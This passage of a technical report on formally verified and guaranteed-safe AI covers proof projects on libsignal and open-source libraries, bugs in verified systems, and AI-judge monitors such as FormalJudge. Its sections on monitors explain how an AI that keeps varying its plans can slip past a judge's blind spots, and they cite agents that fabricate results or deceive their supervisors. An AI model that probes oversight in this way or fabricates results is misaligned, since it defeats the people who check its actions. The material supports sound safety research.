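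Both lists include a compiler because both sets of proofs are about source code. Proving properties of the compiled program instead takes the compiler off the list. The 2009 proof of seL4 covered only its C code. A later proof covers the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler or linker, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, makes the same argument for ordinary PC programs and adds that one method can then cover many programming languages.

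To prove something about a binary, engineers need an accurate model of the processor, and the proof covers only that binary. A new compiler version can produce different machine code from the same source, and engineers then have to redo the proof.

The software underneath the verified program must also be trusted. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests on a verified compression program exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the support code that every compiled Lean program uses.

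Assumptions can also be specific to one project. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the proofs for SP1, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Besides the usual assumptions that Lean and a processor description are correct, those proofs assume that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are right. An auditor therefore has to read each system's list of assumptions.

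### Signal's library and 123 others

Two AI projects from autumn 2026 proved properties of compiled programs, and both have the three parts of a guaranteed-safe design. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind verified libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries.

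| | AlphaProof Code | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The effect of each instruction on a 64-bit Arm processor, and the powers of an attacker | A RISC-V processor and a Linux environment |
| Specification | Secrecy and authentication for one-to-one chats | For any input under 64 MB, a normal exit with no crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Checker | Lean's kernel | Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq |
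| Proof | About 6.5 million lines | About 180 million lines |
| Exclusions | Group chats, servers, phone apps, side channels and key generation | Larger inputs, other entry points, other processors, and wrong results that trigger no failure |

#### AlphaProof Code

AI models and human experts first translated Signal's security goals into Lean. These goals include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation becomes secret again some time after a break-in. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's explanation that human experts reviewed every specification. Teams of AI agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed it against the approved specification.

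The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor rules, a ratio of 250 to 1. DeepMind also ran the system on old versions of Signal with known security flaws. It found the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is the same check as submitting an unsafe controller for the tank, and it is good evidence that the specification isn't so weak that any program would satisfy it.

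The earlier work on Signal Desktop compared recorded runs with a model of the protocol, so it could miss code that no run had reached. These proofs cover every run of the program they describe, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this program is a small test harness built around the library for one-to-one sessions. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* says the proofs exclude, among other things, the phone apps, group chats, side channels and key generation. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026) adds the servers to that list.

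The theorems do not cover key generation. They assume that keys are unpredictable, just as policy B's certificate assumes that the level sensor is accurate. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, even though every theorem would still be true.

DeepMind's agents also audited the finished proof and selected about 1% of the codebase for human experts to look at again. This is a useful extra check, but an auditor shouldn't let the AI decide what needs review. A program can trace which definitions the final theorem depends on, and people should review all of those.

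#### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

*Fuzz tests* feed random inputs into a library through a particular *entry point* and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem converted existing fuzz tests into formal claims about all inputs below a size limit, and Claude proved these claims for 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these claims.

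OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the figure of 180 million lines. It also says the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents. So the search for a proof was useful even where the first attempt failed.

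The specification is much easier to review than Signal's, because nearly the same claim applies to every entry point. It is also weaker, since a library that decoded a photograph into the wrong picture would pass unless the original test checked for that. Most phones and PCs use Arm or x86 processors, so they run different machine code from the RISC-V programs in the proofs.

Both projects had an advantage because their world models consist mostly of processor rules, which manufacturers publish in detail, and don't have to predict what people will do.

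### Where verified systems have failed

The best-known study of failures in verified software is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues. They tested and reviewed the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers work together reliably, each with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

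Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols. The researchers then built a testing tool aimed at the three places where bugs were found, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

The sample is small and the systems were research prototypes, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Still, the proofs held up wherever their assumptions did, which is encouraging. The result also gives an auditor reason to test the connecting layer first. For the tank, that layer is the code that turns a sensor's voltage into "normal" or "high". It may be only twenty lines long, but an error in it could make every certificate worthless.

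Most of Philipp's defects were of the other kind, in which the specification had a gap. In a program for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The program passed every proof because no specification covered the formula. It failed only when it exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent program that follows the same standard. In another case, an encoding routine was correct for the smallest key size and wrong for larger ones, and official test data exposed the error.

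Both cases show why an independent test is still worth running after a proof. OpenSSH's developers, for example, are unlikely to have made the same mistake as the agent.

### Can people review what remains?

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and two examples support this. AlphaProof Code has 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Succinct, the company that makes SP1, the main human bottleneck was the trusted base, and most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until people could read them easily.

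"Assumptions" has to be read broadly, though, because most of the bugs in Fonseca's study came from assumptions about networks and disks that the unverified code failed to meet. A team that reviewed only the formal text would probably have missed many of these bugs.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how hard the review is, because the work depends on how many trusted lines people have to read. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read AlphaProof Code's 26,000 trusted lines in 130 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. Reading all 6.5 million lines of proof would take about 18 years. So the method makes review possible, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch everything. Nobody knows how often serious mistakes survive review in text like this. If one survives in every 100,000 lines, the chance that 26,000 lines contain none is about 77%. If one survives in every 10,000,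 it is about 7%.

Mathematics already has a case where review has fallen behind proof. The company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena Project notes that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem claims, and that its author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the proof succeeded.

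In mathematics, a successful proof is reasonable evidence that a list in the theorem is correct, because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But leaving a danger out of a safety specification makes the remaining claim easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the list of dangers is complete.

Some of the trusted base gets easier to trust over time. Thousands of proofs can rely on the same description of a processor, and each new user may find an error in it. Ho and colleagues make their specifications easier to review by following the published standard line by line where they can. They also run the specifications on official test data and prove expected properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. These methods work because a careful standard already exists and people agree on what the software should do.

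A world model for an AI that advises people or trades in markets would have no such standard to follow, and much of it would apply to only one setting. It could easily be longer than 26,000 lines. Reviewers would also have to judge claims about human behaviour, for which there is no official test data.

The tank is at the other extreme. Its ranges, 2% limit, starting state and checker fit on two or three pages, which the council and an engineer could go through together in an afternoon. If the team adds an operator who reads the AI's messages, the model may need only one more short line, "overrides happen in at most 6% of high hours, whatever the screen shows", but finding out whether that line is true could take years.

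## Explicit assumptions or an AI's judgment

A team that can't wait years to test one assumption about its operator could instead use a trained AI model to judge whether an action is safe. The model would take the proposed pump setting, the tank's log and an instruction such as "don't let the tank overflow", and output "safe" or "unsafe". *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement *LLM-as-a-judge* and describes it as the dominant way to supervise AI agents.

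The judge also relies on some idea of how tanks behave and what counts as an overflow, but both exist only in its weights, the numbers set by training. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scales, its world model is at level 0 because the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Its specification is at level 2 because a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language.

### What a capable agent must contain

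An AI that can reach a wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings, even if nobody built one in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a finite world where the odds of an action leading from one state to another don't change, and where the AI sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal may have several stages, such as "find an engineer, then report the fault", and the number of stages is its depth. The proof assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the AI's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

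The proof recovers the model by giving the AI either-or goals. For the tank, an observer could ask for either "at most five rises in the next 100 normal hours" or "more than five", and see which one the AI pursues. A competent AI tends to pursue the likelier one, so the observer can estimate the odds by moving the dividing line. If p is the true probability of some change and p̂ is the recovered figure, then

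|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The recovered model therefore gets more accurate as the AI masters deeper goals. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. Nayebi's *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026) describes a similar extension to agents that do well on average but not on every goal.

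These results don't cover every AI judge. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to contain any model. Nayebi's example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on below a set temperature without predicting anything. A judge that has learned only to label single actions may be more like the thermostat than like a planner.

### Why the hidden model is hard to audit

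The recovered model can be least accurate, in relative terms, about rare events, which often matter most for safety. Suppose a crew empties the tank after each overflow, so that the theorem applies. Suppose also that an AI achieves goals of depth 100 at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If 1% of high hours really end in an overflow, the formula allows an error of 1.5 percentage points. The recovered figure could be anything from 0% to 2.5%, so policy A's daily bound could be anything from 0% to 3.1%. To guarantee an error below 0.5 percentage points, the AI would have to handle goals of depth about 880.

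An auditor also needs to know δ, which compares the AI with the best possible agent. Working out what the best agent could achieve normally takes a model of the environment, which the auditor lacks. The method also needs a list of states, which is easy to write for the tank but which nobody has for a town.

Even a perfectly recovered world model would not reveal the reasons for the AI's judgments. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved the AI's behaviour contains the model, not that the AI plans with it. The recovered model also contains no safety specification, because it describes what happens, not what is acceptable. Nayebi adds that when an AI sees only part of its world, different hidden causes can produce the same observations. Its behaviour may therefore not reveal whether it attributes a slow drain to a worn pump or a blocked pipe.

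Richens and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that AI systems already solve prediction problems in areas people can't yet model, and that extraction could give supervisors a model in those areas. This seems a good use of the result if engineers treat the extracted model as a draft and test it against measurements, as they would any other model.

### What writing the assumptions down changes

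Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world, and that a world model simply makes those beliefs explicit. The tank example supports the first claim, because an AI judge that approves a policy on the grounds that the level seldom rises relies on that assumption just as the certificate does.

Once the team has written "rises in at most 3% of hours", the council can dispute the figure, an engineer can check it by counting rises, and a named person can be responsible for updating it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures, so a regulator can challenge them. If the council asks an AI judge what rate it assumed, the judge will probably give a number, but its verdict may not have depended on that number.

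An explicit model can also be much simpler than the behaviour it helps to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are shorter than any description of how to play well. They leave open whether the same is true in other domains, and suggest that for some systems it may be easier to make the policy itself readable.

A written model exposes existing assumptions, but it also adds new ones because people have to simplify. The three-state model treats all normal levels alike, which is why the power-saving policy passed verification. An AI judge trained on logs from thousands of tanks might have flagged it immediately. A figure like 1.25% also looks more reliable than "this seems fine", so people may stop looking for problems.

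Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. That is reasonable for guarantees, but an AI judge can reduce risk without guaranteeing anything. For example, it may recognise a threatening message although nobody can define one in a model's variables. The argument shows that an AI judge also needs assumptions, but it doesn't show that written assumptions are more accurate.

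### Twenty attempts

Suppose a judge misses 5% of unsafe plans, each independently. The chance that it stops 20 unsafe plans in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A judge that misses only one unsafe plan in 1,000 does about as badly over 1,000 unsafe plans, and an AI can produce that many with little compute.

Monitors' real miss rates are hard to establish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) refined its monitor for cheating several times and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases and judged everything its revised monitor missed to be minor.

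The independence assumption can overstate or understate the risk. If the judge always gives the same plan the same verdict, resubmitting that plan gains nothing. But an AI that varies its plans until one passes has found a blind spot it can use again. A second judge with the same miss rate would cut the 64% to about 5% if its misses were unrelated to the first judge's, but two models trained on similar text will probably share some misses.

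The 64% figure also assumes that a rejection has no consequences for the AI. If the team shut the system down at the first rejection, an AI that submitted only unsafe plans would have a 5% chance of getting one through, because the judge would have to miss the first one. But if the judge also rejects 5% of safe plans, the team would have a 64% chance of shutting down a safe system within 20 plans.

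A sound checker never passes a plan that is unsafe under the model, however many times an AI tries, because no valid certificate exists for such a plan. An AI that keeps searching will instead find plans, like the power-saving policy, that are safe under the model but unsafe in reality, and the checker will catch none of them.

The checker's errors are easier to repair than an AI judge's. Once engineers correct a gap in the world model, every policy that relied on that gap will fail verification. They can also retrain a judge on a plan it missed, but they can't easily show that it now detects similar plans, or that retraining hasn't caused it to miss plans it previously detected.

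### FormalJudge

Zhou and colleagues' FormalJudge, from February 2026, combines learned judgment with a formal check. A language model splits the user's request into small factual questions. An ordinary program answers the questions it can from the agent's log, and the language model answers the rest. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, and a solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

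In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and says that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total is within budget, but the solver finds that the hotel starts a day early, which an AI judge might overlook. The formal specification also contains an error, because it requires only that the hotel start no earlier than the arrival date. A booking from 17 March would pass even though it breaks the user's instruction.

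Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on the logs of seven AI agents, using Claude 4.5 Opus as the language model. Averaged over the seven agents, the accuracies were:

| What the judge had to detect | AI judge | AI judge that can write Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Broken constraints in bookings and orders | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

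The paper reports an average improvement of 16.6% over AI judges. FormalJudge also helped weak judges supervise strong agents. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, it detected deception by agents ten times that size with over 90% accuracy. The other AI judges scored 78–85% on the smallest agents but 62–71% on the largest.

It is less clear that the proofs caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues credit the mathematical guarantee, but once the facts are fixed, the solver only has to evaluate one formula on one set of values. A correct Python program would give the same answer. Much of the gain may come from asking small factual questions instead of one large one.

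"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three frontier models, one of which was Claude 4.5 Opus. A mistake they shared would count as correct. FormalJudge also misjudged roughly a quarter of the unsafe-behaviour cases, so it is not a sound checker. Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes breaks down the request wrongly or misreads the log. The solver can't detect either mistake. FormalJudge also has no world model to predict what an action will cause, so it covers only part of what a guaranteed-safe system needs.

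### The verifier tax

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't get its task done. In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which a verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and within the rules. They call this gap the *verifier tax* and suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it.

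The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In the simplest design, the agent acted directly. In another, a verifier that knew the rules reviewed each action first and could send it back. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last attempt through.

This verifier was the same small language model that had proposed the action, given different instructions, and not a formal checker. It did not cause the low rate of safe completion. Without any verifier, agents completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely, depending on the model and the setting, and with the verifier they completed between 0% and 4.7%. The verifier clearly increased the amount of text processed, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

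The 94% figure also needs careful interpretation. It comes from the larger model's conversations for the shop, and a separate audit found invented customer or order numbers in 93.7% of those conversations. The verifier probably missed most of these violations. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing this part of the judgment with ordinary code that checks whether each number appeared earlier in the records. The study is therefore better evidence against using a weak AI judge for an exact rule than against formal checking.

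A sound checker would still need a safe alternative to offer after a rejection. For the tank, that is policy A. Dantas and colleagues' system, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, which increased the number of tasks its agents completed. Precise feedback can also help, but it doesn't replace a safe alternative. When FormalJudge's feedback identified the exact condition Claude 4.5 Opus had broken, the model's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 30.8% to 49.4%.

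### Letting AI draft and veto

AI can write much of an explicit model, while people audit it and a checker verifies what follows from it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as *probabilistic programs*, which are ordinary code with random steps. People can read such a program and test its predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making those predictions accurate enough.

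An AI judge can also work alongside the checker, with the power to reject plans but not to approve them. The tank's judge could read the weather forecast and the mechanic's notes, which the three-state model leaves out, and replace any pump setting it doubts with policy A's. Policy A's settings always pass the hourly test, so the 1.25% bound still holds under the model, however bad the judge's decisions are. The only harm from unnecessary vetoes would be wasted electricity.

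Suppose one in 1,000 settings that pass the checker exploits a gap in the model, and the judge catches 95% of these. Then one in 20,000 settings that pass the checker would exploit a gap and also get past the judge. An AI that searched for such settings would find them more often, but getting past both would be no easier than getting past the checker alone. The guarantee would disappear if the judge could also approve settings that the checker had rejected.

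### The disinterested predictor

Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead try to make learned judgment itself trustworthy. Their predictor is the core of a design called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Language models learn to continue text as its writers would, and some writers have an agenda. The predictor's training data instead record most text as "this person wrote X" and treat X as a separate claim, which may be true or false. Users then ask how likely X is, rather than what people would write about it. An answer is "honest" here, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the data and prior beliefs and not on the effects the answer might have.

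The predictor's knowledge of the world remains in its weights, but a second component, the Explainer, can make some of it visible by listing the statements an answer relies on. The predictor gives each statement a probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have beliefs it can't put into words.

A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with staying silent. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a forecast would raise the tank's daily overflow risk from 1.25% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.48, so a threshold of 0.4 would block it. The same threshold would allow a rise from 20% to 25%, which adds about 0.29. Because the rule permits larger increases in probability when the risk is already high,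 a team might also want an absolute limit on the risk.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

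Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harm that is hard to bring about would take many coordinated false answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern a design that still lacks a complete method for preparing the training data. Relying on this theorem means trusting a whole training process instead of checking a certificate for one particular policy.

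The theorem also covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals. It excludes misuse, hostile queries and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Another AI could exploit those mistakes. If the predictor judged that AI's plans and missed 5% of the unsafe ones because of such mistakes, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe plans got through would be 64%, assuming independent misses.

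Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Wiblin, the interviewer, said critics doubt that it would be so technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

### Which decisions suit which method

The choice between a formal checker and an AI judge depends mainly on whether people can write down what might go wrong, how hard an AI will search for a way past the check, and whether mistakes can be undone. A formal checker is worth the effort for exact rules that an AI will probe thousands of times. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verifying another system to cost much less once engineers have built the specifications and tools, whereas thorough testing costs about as much each time. An AI judge makes more sense where context matters and errors are easy to correct.

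| Decision | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The next pump setting | A checker, plus an AI judge that can only veto | Engineers can measure the tank, and the judge may notice what the model omits. |
| Whether a customer number is genuine | Ordinary code | The records settle it. |
| Whether a draft notice to residents is clear | An AI judge, with people reviewing a sample | Nobody can define clarity formally, and the team can correct a notice. |
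| How likely a new type of pump is to fail | An honest predictor, then tests | Early estimates have to draw on varied evidence, and tests can correct them. |
| Whether an AI may write freely to the operator during a flood | None of these alone | The operator's reaction is hard to model, and a mistake may be irreversible. |

In the last case, the team can change the decision by limiting the AI to a few fixed messages or fitting the interlock on the pump, instead of looking for a better judge.
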